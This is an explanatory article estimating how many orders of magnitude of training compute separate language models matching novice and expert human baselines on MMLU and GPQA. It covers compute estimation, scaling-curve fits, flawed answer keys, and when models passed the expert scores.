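# How much training compute separates matching a novice from matching an expert: human baselines on language model scaling curves

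## Scaling curves, human baselines and crossing points

Developers test large language models on exams that people can also take, such as multiple-choice questions in law or medicine, graduate science problems, university entrance exams and competition mathematics. Many of the papers that introduce these tests also report how people scored. A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same test that the models take. A novice baseline comes from people without specialist training in the subject and an expert baseline from people with it, though each study draws the line differently. Models trained with more computation tend to score higher. Researchers can therefore plot model scores against training computation, mark both human baselines on the plot, and read off how much more computation it takes to match an expert than to match a novice.

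The compute gap between novice and expert helps forecasters estimate how long AI will be better than an ordinary person at some kind of work but worse than a specialist. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, puts the yearly growth in training compute at around 15-fold, counting better methods as well as bigger training runs. That is about 1.2 factors of ten a year. At that rate, AI would cross a gap of one factor of ten in about ten months. A gap of six would take about five years, giving employers and regulators much more time to see expert-level systems coming. The essay also guesses, with very wide error bars, that each factor of ten improves a model by roughly one standard deviation of human ability within a profession. In a profession of two million people, about five standard deviations separate the median from the very best,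 so going from one to the other would take about five factors of ten. The guess rests partly on a human baseline, the rankings of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, among human exam-takers.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers, used to train a model. Developers seldom disclose it. They more often disclose the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the number of tokens, which are the words and pieces of words in the training text. These two numbers are enough for a rough estimate of training compute.

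For each token of training text, the computer first runs the model forward to produce a prediction. This costs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass then works out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. It costs about twice as much as the forward pass, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, because at each layer of the model it has to compute two sets of corrections, and each set takes about as many operations as going forward. Two operations forward and four backward make six. With N parameters and D training tokens, the estimate is

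C ≈ 6 × N × D

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the parameters times the tokens is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the figure that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The same formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and the table of model details in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23.

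For a mixture-of-experts model, N has to count only the active parameters, because the model uses a fraction of its parameters for each token. *UberWeb* (2026) lists one such model, Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active. Using the total for N would overstate its training compute about thirtyfold. If a developer discloses neither parameters nor tokens, researchers can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed that real training runs achieve, typically 30% to 50%.

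The formula covers pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, which then teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. This omission was small for models up to about 2024, but it matters more for recent ones because their developers put far more compute into reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards successful answers.

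### Orders of magnitude and the scaling curve

Training runs differ so much in size that researchers compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of 10, two OOMs is a factor of 100, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3. Llama 3.1 405B took 120 times the compute of GPT-3, or about 2.1 OOMs more.

A scaling curve plots model performance against the logarithm of training compute, so that each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. The logarithm suits the way pretraining works. Developers track pretraining by the loss, a penalty for giving low probability to the token that actually came next. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, work with a formula in which the loss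 falls towards a floor of 1.7 as compute grows:

L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Under this formula, each tenfold increase in training compute removes about 30% of the remaining loss above the floor, whether from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP or from 10^25 to 10^26.

The relationship between loss and test scores is less simple. As the loss falls, accuracy on a test usually stays low for a while, then climbs steeply, then levels off. Researchers fit this S-shaped curve with a sigmoid function. Meta used this approach to predict its flagship model's scores before training it. The team trained small models on between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and measured how much probability each gave to the correct answers on a test. It related that probability to compute, then used a sigmoid to relate accuracy to the probability. On the ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast extrapolated across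 four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly below the finished model's score.

Meta could do this because its models shared a recipe. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fits a separate sigmoid for every test and every training dataset, because the relationship between loss and accuracy depended on the data. A curve through models from many developers is rougher still. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind notable models, plotted scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice set of graduate-level science questions. Most models below 10^24 FLOP did no better than guessing, and above that level scores rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute.

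Some researchers have tried to locate human-level performance without test-takers. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, asked how much text a judge would have to read to tell a model's writing from a person's, and converted the answer into compute using the loss formula and 6ND. They were partly reacting to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which relied on comparisons with biology and spanned more than 20 OOMs. They described their own estimate as highly speculative. Human baselines on a test are narrower in scope, but they provide two fixed scores, novice and expert, on a curve that real models have already climbed at least partly.

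### The crossing point and the compute width

The crossing point of a baseline is the training compute at which the scaling curve reaches it. The compute width, W, is the distance in OOMs between the novice and the expert crossing points:

W = log10(C_expert) − log10(C_novice)

If the curve reaches the novice score at 10^23 FLOP and the expert score at 10^26, the width is 3 OOMs, and matching the expert takes a thousand times as much compute as matching the novice. Because the width depends only on this ratio, an error that inflates every compute estimate by the same factor cancels out, but errors that differ from model to model do not. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, gives an uncertainty of a factor of 3 in either direction for the best-documented models and 31 for the worst.

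Where the curve is straight, there is a shortcut that skips the crossing points altogether:

W = (expert score − novice score) / slope

Suppose novices score 35%, experts score 80%, and models gain 15 points per OOM. The 45-point gap then spans 45 / 15 = 3 OOMs. At the 12 points per OOM that Epoch AI found on GPQA Diamond, the same gap would span 3.75 OOMs. At 15 points per OOM, a five-point error in either human baseline changes the estimate by a third of an OOM.

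### Chance, floors and ceilings

On a four-option test, someone who knows nothing will average 25%. This is the chance level, g. A common correction assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses blindly. If the share of questions known is a, the expected score p is a + (1 − a) × g, and solving for a gives

a = (p − g) / (1 − g)

A raw 35% becomes 13%, and a raw 80% becomes 73%. The correction doesn't change the width in the toy example, because the gap grows to 60 points and the slope to 20 points per OOM, and 60 / 20 is still 3. But it shows how close a novice baseline is to chance, and it allows comparison with tests without answer options, where 35% is a much greater achievement. The correction crudely assumes that test-takers who don't know an answer guess at random among all the options. In practice, they often rule out one option and guess among the rest, and models can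 even score below chance. Mistral 7B, a small model, scored 14% on GPQA Diamond, and Epoch AI attributes such results to models failing to understand the question format.

Near the floor and the ceiling the straight line breaks down, and the toy example can show by how much. Replace the line with a sigmoid that runs from 25% to 100% and rises by 15 points per OOM at its steepest. If x is the logarithm of compute, x0 the midpoint of the climb and k the steepness, the curve is

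p(x) = 25 + 75 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x0)))

The sigmoid's steepest slope is 75k / 4, so k is 0.8. The distance from 35% to 80% on this curve is 3.6 OOMs, a little more than the line gave. If the expert score is 95% instead, the line gives 4 OOMs and the sigmoid 5.6, because the sigmoid gains its last few points slowly. If the expert stays at 80% but the novice scores 27%, barely above guessing, the line gives 3.5 OOMs and the sigmoid 5.8. Lowering the novice score by eight points, a difference that another batch of novices might easily produce, adds more than 2 OOMs on the sigmoid.

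The ceiling is a further difficulty because nobody knows in advance where it lies. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. The fit levelled off at 80% because no model in their data had scored higher, but Llama 3.1 405B had already reached 87.3%. The fitted curve would never cross an expert baseline above 80%. The same S-shape appears when developers spend the compute on reinforcement learning instead. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports steadier fits after leaving out the earliest, low-compute part of the run. One way around floors and ceilings is to place many tests and models on a single scale, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does.

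### Raw and effective compute

So far "compute" has meant raw compute, the number of operations the chips performed. Better training methods and better data let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a new method needs a tenth of the compute older methods needed, a 10^24 FLOP run that uses it counts as 10^25 effective FLOP.

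Raw training compute is a poor guide to how well a model performs. In Epoch AI's data, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond after an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training. DeepSeek-V2, released eleven months later, scored 42% with about a twentieth of that compute. Raw compute has since become an even poorer guide. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays company statements that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. That is less than three times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which is two years older and far weaker.

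A better method moves the scaling curve to the left. If it moves the whole curve by the same distance, both crossing points shift together and the width stays the same. The shift may not always be even, though. Epoch AI's newsletter describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. A method whose advantage grows with scale makes the curve steeper, which reduces the width.

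Each width therefore needs a date. The cleanest widths come from comparing models released at the same time and trained in much the same way, as Meta's three Llama 3.1 models nearly were. The compute figures here use the 6ND formula, with about 15 trillion tokens for the two smaller models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 69.4% | 32.8% |
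| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 83.6% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 87.3% | 51.1% |

From the smallest model to the middle one, both scores rise by about 15 points per OOM, the same slope as in the toy example. From the middle one to the largest, they rise by only 5 or 6. On MMLU, an approaching ceiling could explain the change, but a GPQA score of 51% is far below the maximum. Part of the reason may be that Meta used the largest model to improve the smaller ones during post-training, which raised their scores with compute that the formula does not count for them. Meta also trained the smaller models for much longer than is efficient, which has the opposite effect, since a better-proportioned model would have scored higher for the same FLOP. Even within one family, a 45-point gap could therefore correspond to 3 OOMs or to 8 or 9, depending on which pair of models sets the slope.

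The other kind of width is measured along the frontier, the strongest models of each period, from the first model to match novices to the first one, years later, to match experts. Developers improved their methods in the meantime, so the ratio of raw compute understates how much more compute the older methods would have needed. If the two models are three years apart and the second used 100 times the compute of the first, the raw width is 2 OOMs. The effective width also depends on how fast methods improved. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares an older estimate of about 3 times a year with its own of 16 to 60 times, which applies to models catching up with a level that others have already reached. Over three years, the older rate would give an effective width of 3.4 OOMs, and a rate of 16 times a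 year would give 5.6.

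## MMLU: crowd workers at 34.5% and an estimated expert at 89.8%

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) was for several years the standard general-knowledge exam for language models. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports both of the human scores needed to calculate a compute width. The dataset has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics and high school geography to professional law and medicine. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. The test uses 14,079 of them, with at least 100 per subject, and the rest serve as worked examples or for tuning.

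The researchers showed each model up to five solved questions from the same subject and then a new one. They took the model's answer to be whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gave the highest probability.

### Where the two human figures came from

The novice baseline of 34.5% is the measured accuracy of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. The workers had no special training in the subjects. Nguyen, Fang and Oberski (2024) object in *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed benCHmarking of Large Language Models* that a score from such a convenience sample does not generalise to any wider population.

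Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the expert baseline without having anyone take the test. Many MMLU questions come from practice material for real exams, so the researchers looked up how well the 95th-percentile candidate does on those exams. For example, that candidate gets around 87% right on the US medical licensing exams, whose practice questions make up MMLU's professional medicine section. Where they could find no such statistic, they made an educated guess. Their estimate for the whole test was about 89.8%.

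The "expert" is therefore a composite of many people, each near the top of the candidates for one exam. In high school psychology, the expert needs to know only as much as a very good pupil. In medicine the bar is higher, because a 95th-percentile score on a licensing exam is above that of most people who pass. No single person could be expected to score 89.8% across all 57 subjects. The crowd workers were ordinary people answering questions on subjects that most of them had never studied.

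### Placing both figures on the curve

Hendrycks and colleagues tested four versions of GPT-3 on MMLU, which OpenAI offered as Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. They took these to be the models with 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). OpenAI trained every size on 300 billion tokens, so the 6ND formula gives the training compute of each.

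| Model | MMLU score | Parameters, according to Hendrycks and colleagues | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 25.9% | 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^21 |
| Babbage | 24.9% | 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| Curie | 26.0% | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Davinci | 43.9% | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |

The three smaller models did about as well as guessing, and only Davinci beat the crowd workers, so the novice crossing point must lie between Curie and Davinci. The simplest way to place it is to draw a straight line between those two models' scores on a logarithmic compute axis. The line rises 17.9 points over 1.13 OOMs. The crowd workers' score is 8.5 points above Curie's, or 47% of the way up, which puts the crossing 0.54 OOMs above Curie, at about 8 × 10^22 FLOP.

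For the expert end, the natural candidate is GPT-4, which scored 86.4% according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI withheld the training compute, and Epoch AI estimates it at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 was still 3.4 points short of the expert line, so it gives a lower bound on the width:

W ≥ log10(2.1 × 10^25 / 8 × 10^22) ≈ 2.4 OOMs

On these figures, matching the estimated expert takes at least 260 times as much training compute as matching a crowd worker. This ratio isn't in any of the sources. It combines numbers that different groups published for other purposes, and some of them are uncertain.

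The size assumed for Curie is probably wrong. OpenAI did not publish the sizes of the models it offered, so EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, ran Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci on several older tests and compared the results with those in the GPT-3 paper. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, Curie scored 68.5%, between the 67.4% OpenAI had reported for its model with 6.7 billion parameters and the 70.9% for the one with 13 billion. Across the tests, the four models lined up best with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, respectively. EleutherAI called this suggestive but not ironclad. A list from OpenAI, quoted in the forum thread *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, also matches Curie to the 6.7-billion model. At that size, Curie's training compute falls to 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP,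 the novice crossing moves to 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP and the width grows to 2.6 OOMs.

Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute from the hardware and the length of the training run, and labels the estimate low-precision. If it is off by a factor of 3 in either direction, the width changes by about half an order of magnitude. The two scores are comparable, though, because OpenAI measured GPT-4's 86.4% before post-training and gave the model five worked examples per question, much as Hendrycks and colleagues did with GPT-3.

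GPT-4 scored 3.4 points below the expert estimate, and closing that gap could take substantially more compute. Between Meta's two larger Llama 3.1 models, MMLU scores rose by only about 5 points per OOM. At that rate, GPT-4 would have needed another 0.7 OOMs to reach 89.8%, which would bring the width to 3.1 OOMs, or 3.3 with the smaller Curie.

All of these widths are in raw compute. Developers improved their methods in the nearly three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which would add about 1.4 OOMs of effective compute at the older estimate of a threefold gain per year.

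### A novice score close to guessing

The novice end of the calculation is less robust than the expert end because 34.5% is close to the 25% expected from guessing. Correcting for guessing lowers the crowd workers' score from 34.5% to about 13% and the expert's from 89.8% to about 86%.

Near chance, a score is a poor guide to training compute. Curie scored 0.1 points higher than Ada with nearly 20 times the training compute, if EleutherAI's sizes are right. A baseline at 26% could therefore match almost any amount of compute in that range. The crowd workers scored higher, but at a level where accuracy has only begun to climb with compute, and nobody tested a GPT-3 model there. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* has the same gap in its data for DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla models. In both families, the models trained with about 10^22 FLOP scored near chance, those trained with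 about 5 × 10^23 FLOP scored far above it, and there were no models in between.

The straight line from Curie to Davinci is therefore a convenient approximation. A sigmoid that rises from 25% to 100% and passes through both models' scores reaches 34.5% at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice the compute that the line gives. The table shows how much the width depends on the choice of curve and on the novices' exact score.

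| Assumption | Novice crossing (FLOP) | Distance to GPT-4 (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, Curie at 13 billion parameters | 8.0 × 10^22 | 2.4 |
| Straight line, Curie at 6.7 billion parameters | 5.7 × 10^22 | 2.6 |
| As above, but novices score 30% | 2.5 × 10^22 | 2.9 |
| As above, but novices score 40% | 1.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 |
| Sigmoid, Curie at 6.7 billion parameters, novices at 34.5% | 1.3 × 10^23 | 2.2 |

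Unless we assume a shape for the curve, the GPT-3 scores show only that the crossing lies between Curie and Davinci, so the distance from it to GPT-4 could be anywhere from 1.8 to 3.2 OOMs.

The prompt format also affects the estimate. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed the worked examples, Davinci's score fell to about 37.7%, while the smaller models stayed around 25%. A straight line through those scores reaches the crowd workers' level at 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Other models of the period give different estimates of the crossing. UnifiedQA, which its developers fine-tuned on other question-answering datasets, scored 48.9% with only 11 billion parameters. CodeSOTA, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a score of 67.5% for Chinchilla, which was trained with less than twice Davinci's compute.

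An average over 57 subjects also doesn't show which questions a test-taker got right. Davinci scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry. It did better on college medicine (47.4%) than on elementary mathematics (29.9%), which few people would. There are no published subject scores for the crowd workers, but they probably earned many of their points on arithmetic and everyday knowledge. A model that matches their 34.5% average likely did so by answering different questions correctly.

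### Wrong answer keys and the expert line

The expert baseline is also imperfect, because some MMLU questions have the wrong answer marked as correct and even someone who knew everything would lose points on them. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that 6.49% of MMLU's questions have some flaw. Fourteen experts checked the answers to 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject, 5,700 in all, and searched for the original sources. The team then weighted the results by subject size.

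That figure is sometimes mistaken for the rate of wrong keys, which is much lower, at 1.42% of questions. The other flaws lower a knowledgeable test-taker's score less, and the last column below is a rough guess at how much such a person would still score.

| Flaw | Share of MMLU questions | Expected score of someone who knows the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | 1.42% | 0% |
| No correct option | 0.62% | 25% |
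| Several correct options | 1.54% | 50% |
| Unclear question or options | 2.91% | 25% to 100% |

A perfect test-taker would lose about 2.7 points on the questions in the first three rows, and another 2.2 if they had to guess on the unclear questions. The practical ceiling of MMLU is therefore between 95% and 97%. In the worst case, where they are marked wrong on every flawed question, it is 93.5%.

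All of these ceilings are above 89.8%, so a model can still reach the expert line, but the flaws make that harder than it should be. The crowd workers took the flawed MMLU itself, whereas the expert figure comes largely from results on real exams, whose official keys are presumably sound. An expert who would get 89.8% on a clean version of MMLU would get about 85.5% to 87.5% on the flawed one. GPT-4's 86.4% falls in the middle of that range. On this reading, GPT-4 had already matched the estimated expert in March 2023, and 2.4 OOMs (2.6 with the smaller Curie) is an estimate of the novice-to-expert gap rather than a minimum.

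Leaving the line at 89.8% has the opposite effect, because the curve flattens as it nears its ceiling. On a sigmoid as steep as the one in the toy example, lowering the ceiling from 100% to 97% or 95% delays the crossing of 89.8% by 0.4 to 0.8 OOMs. That extra compute would only make up for the flaws in the test, without adding to the model's knowledge of medicine or law.

The flaws are spread unevenly across subjects. In virology, 57% of the checked questions were flawed, and a third had the wrong answer key. None of the ten leading models that Gema and colleagues compared scored above 60% on the full set of virology questions, but they scored between 86% and 93% on the questions without flaws. In professional medicine, only one question in 100 was flawed. A width for one subject could therefore be badly wrong even if the average across subjects is tolerable.

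Later work supports the view that the flaws lower models' scores, though it mostly reuses the same labels. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) matched the labels to 5,984 questions, of which 6.25% had a flaw, and found from the answers of hundreds of models that the flawed questions were much harder. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) had only 9 flawed questions among the 373 it matched, or 2.4%, but that is a small sample. The labels also depend on judgement. In the five subjects where Gema and colleagues had several people check the same questions, agreement ranged from near perfect in formal logic to moderate in human sexuality.

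Models can also exceed the ceiling by learning the wrong answer keys. Gema and colleagues found that in law and formal logic some models did at least as well on flawed questions as on sound ones, and suspected memorisation. Leaked questions inflate scores on sound questions too, since rewording MMLU's questions lowered six models' scores by an average of 7.0 points in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026).

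### When models passed the line

Google reported the first score above 89.8% in December 2023. Its Gemini Ultra model reached 90.0%, but only with a procedure described in *Gemini* (2023). The model generated 32 lines of reasoning for each question and gave the majority answer if enough of them agreed. Otherwise, it gave its single most likely answer. Using only that single answer, Gemini Ultra scored 84.0%. The 32-sample procedure raised GPT-4's score from 84.2% to 87.3%, still below the expert estimate.

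Epoch AI puts Gemini Ultra's training compute at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Taken at face value, that gives a width of 2.8 OOMs, or 2.9 with the smaller Curie. Part of Gemini Ultra's score came from the evaluation procedure, so a model answering each question once would probably have needed more training compute. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because Epoch AI based its compute estimate partly on Gemini Ultra's benchmark scores.

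The circularity is worse for the next model to pass the 89.8% expert estimate, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. There's AI For That's *MMLU*, another collection of published scores, lists it at 90.4% in June 2024, without worked examples. Epoch AI estimated the model's training compute entirely from scores on tests such as MMLU, so that figure can't independently show how much compute an MMLU score requires. The date the model passed the expert estimate is also debatable, since CodeSOTA lists it at 88.7%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed in April 2025 with 90.2%.

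CodeSOTA's list, last updated in March 2026, has OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on top with 92.4%, so the best score has risen by only 2.4 points in more than two years, while models improved greatly on harder tests. Some of the site's dates are doubtful and it mixes results from different prompting methods, so the exact order of the leading models means little. With a practical ceiling of 95% to 97%, MMLU has perhaps three to five points left, too few to show how much further training compute improves models.

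## GPQA: specialist and non-specialist validators on graduate science questions

MMLU's expert line is an educated guess about how specialists would do, whereas GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) has scores from both specialists and outsiders who attempted its questions. David Rein and colleagues at New York University and Anthropic released it in late 2023. The standard version has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Specialists in those subjects wrote all the questions. "Google-proof" means an intelligent outsider with a search engine should still get them wrong.

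The *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests models, reproduces one of the questions. The solver gets the lifetimes of two quantum states and must choose which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell the states apart. Short-lived states have blurred energies, so the solver has to work out the size of the blur and pick the only difference large enough to stand out from it.

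### Two groups of validators

Rein describes the procedure in a post on an NYU website. Two specialists in the question writer's field answered each question, and the writer could revise it once, after the first specialist responded. Three non-experts, who held PhDs in other fields or were studying for them, also answered it and could search the web freely. The budget allowed about 15 minutes for each specialist's answer and 20 for each non-expert's. Rein's team paid almost $100 an hour on average and offered large bonuses for correct answers, and the non-experts spent more than 35 minutes per question. The dataset cost about $120,000, not counting Rein's salary.

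The non-experts scored 34% and the in-field validators 65%. The 65% covers every question that the writers submitted, including some that Rein's team later dropped. The team then read through the specialists' responses. In a quarter of the cases where a specialist had disagreed with the writer, the specialist described making a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement gives the second figure that papers often quote:

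65% + 0.25 × 35% ≈ 74%

Rein uses the 74% figure to estimate how many of the questions have a sound answer. The 65% figure is fairer for comparing people with models, because models get no credit for answers they would have corrected on a second look.

Correcting for guessing lowers the non-experts' score from 34% to 12% and the specialists' from 65% to 53%. The same correction gives 13% for the crowd workers on MMLU. The GPQA non-experts, who had PhDs, a search engine and half an hour per question, were therefore about as close to guessing as untrained crowd workers were on MMLU.

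### How the Diamond questions were chosen

Most developers report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that Rein's team picked for being both sound and hard. A question qualified if at most one of the three non-experts had answered it correctly and either both specialists had, or one had and the other had made a clear mistake. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, which collects human baselines from many benchmarks, lists scores of 81.2% for the specialists and 21.9% for the non-experts on these questions.

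| Group | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with web access | All | 34% |
| In-field validators | All | 65% |
| In-field validators, discounting clear mistakes | All | 74% |
| Non-experts with web access | Diamond | 21.9% |
| In-field validators | Diamond | 81.2% |
| PhDs recruited by OpenAI | Diamond | 69.7% |

The gap between the two groups of validators grew from 31 to 59 percentage points, although no one answered any question again. Much of that growth follows from the rule for selecting Diamond questions. The rule allowed at most one of the three non-experts to be right on each question, so their average could not exceed 33%. It also required at least one of the two specialists to be right, so their average could not fall below 50%.

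A simple model shows how strong the effect is. Suppose that every non-expert has the same probability p of answering any question correctly, and that all questions are equally hard. The chance that none of the three is right is (1 − p)^3, and the chance that exactly one is right is 3p(1 − p)^2. Keeping only the questions where one of these happened, the average score s is

s = p / (1 + 2p)

Non-experts who guess blindly have p = 25% and would appear to score 17% on the selected questions. With p = 34%, their actual average, they would appear to score 20%. Their real score on these questions was 21.9%, so selection alone could account for nearly the whole drop from 34%, and the Diamond questions may be no harder for non-experts than the rest. A new group of non-experts would probably score above 21.9%, because nobody would have removed the questions they got right.

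The same thing happened to the specialists in the opposite direction. Their 81.2% implies that both were right on about 62% of Diamond questions and only one was right on the other 38%. According to some descriptions of Diamond, both specialists had to be correct on every question, but then their score would have been 100%.

In 2024 OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. The Policy Lab lists their score as 69.7%, and a news report quoted on the website Human Progress puts it at just under 70%. Their answers were not used to choose the questions, so 69.7% is the better estimate of how a specialist does on Diamond. It is 11.5 points below the validators' score, a gap equal to almost one order of magnitude (OOM) of compute at the 12 points per OOM that Epoch AI found on this test. Question selection probably explains much of the difference, but the two groups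 may also have differed in ability or effort. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that contradictory claims about human-level AI come partly from differences in which people researchers sampled.

Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, another leaderboard, lists 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts as if these baselines applied to the 198 Diamond questions, but both come from the full set. Readers who compare Diamond scores with that 65% will think models passed the experts earlier than they did.

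### A novice baseline below guessing

Non-experts scored 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Correcting for guessing gives −4%, which cannot be the share of questions they knew. A scaling curve that starts at chance and rises with compute never passes through 21.9%, so Diamond has no novice crossing point.

A few models score that low. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek LLM 67B got 21% after about 8 × 10^23 FLOP of training, and Yi-1.5-34B got 6% after almost as much. But scores that far below chance usually mean the model mishandled the answer format, so matching such a model to the non-experts would be meaningless.

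The remaining options are to start measuring from chance or to use the 34% from the full set. Starting from chance overstates the distance from novice to expert, because it measures models' progress from knowing nothing. Using the 34% mixes two sets of questions, though the selection model suggests that outsiders answering Diamond for the first time might not score much lower.

### From chance to the expert line

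Four models in Epoch AI's data show how scores rose with compute. The compute figure for Llama 3-70B is a little higher than the 6ND estimate because Epoch AI averaged that estimate with one based on chip hours.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 8.1 × 10^23 | 25% |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 38% |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 33% |
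| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 51% |

Meta's three models gained 26 points over 1.7 OOMs, or about 16 points per OOM. This is steeper than the 12 points Epoch AI found across all developers, and some of the difference reflects a year of better methods. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, used 2.7 times as much compute as Llama 3-70B but scored lower. A line with a slope of 12 through Llama 3.1-405B would predict 48% for GPT-4, which is 15 points too high. GPT-4 performed like a model on that line with about a seventeenth of its compute.

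At 12 points per OOM, the compute between chance and each expert line is

(81.2 − 25) / 12 = 4.7 OOMs

(69.7 − 25) / 12 = 3.7 OOMs

Starting from the borrowed novice score of 34% gives 3.9 and 3.0 OOMs instead. These widths assume that the line is straight from chance to the expert score, which is doubtful at both ends. Near the bottom, scores vary so much that it is hard to tell where they start to rise. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, scored 32% with about half the compute of Llama 2-70B, which scored no better than guessing. The top was extrapolated, since no model with a compute estimate in these data had scored above 51%.

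### What the trend predicted

In mid-2024, Llama 3.1-405B was the best-scoring model with known training compute, at 30 points below the validators' 81.2%. At 12 points per OOM, closing that gap would take another 2.5 OOMs, or about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP in total. Matching the 69.7% that OpenAI's PhDs scored would take 1.6 OOMs more than Llama 3.1-405B, or about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in total.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, or 0.7 OOMs. Starting from Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024, a model on this trend would have matched the PhDs in autumn 2026 and the validators in early 2028.

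This extrapolation uses Epoch AI's slope, but Epoch AI did not present it as a forecast. Denain (2025) pointed out in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that the trend excludes many of the best models, such as OpenAI's o1, because nobody had estimates of their compute, and that newer models, including DeepSeek-R1, beat older ones trained with the same amount. The extrapolation still shows how far off a reader of the scaling curve could have been in the summer of 2024.

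### When models passed the experts

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, seven weeks after Meta released Llama 3.1-405B. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 was the first model to beat the recruited PhDs. With a single attempt per question, o1 scored 77.3%. The early version released that day, o1-preview, scored 73.3%, and OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-4o, had scored 50.6%. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering, which raised its score in a way that the pretraining trend does not include.

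Independent tests put both models closer to the trend line. Epoch AI measured o1-preview at 70%, which is 0.3 points above the PhDs and well within the statistical error. Vals AI measured o1 at 73.2%. Even so, a model reached the PhDs' level about two years earlier than the trend predicted.

o1's scores also varied widely by subject. With one attempt per question, it scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. It outscored GPT-4o by 33 points in physics but only 8 in biology. Against the overall expert score of 69.7%, o1 was far ahead in physics and behind in chemistry. OpenAI claimed only that the model was better at some of the problems a PhD would be expected to solve.

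Models passed the validators' 81.2% in the spring of 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was borderline, because Epoch AI measured it at 84.8% and Vals AI measured an experimental version, released in March, at 80.8%. OpenAI's o3, released in April, scored 83.3% in OpenAI's own testing and 84.1% in Vals AI's. The trend had implied a date of early 2028, nearly three years later.

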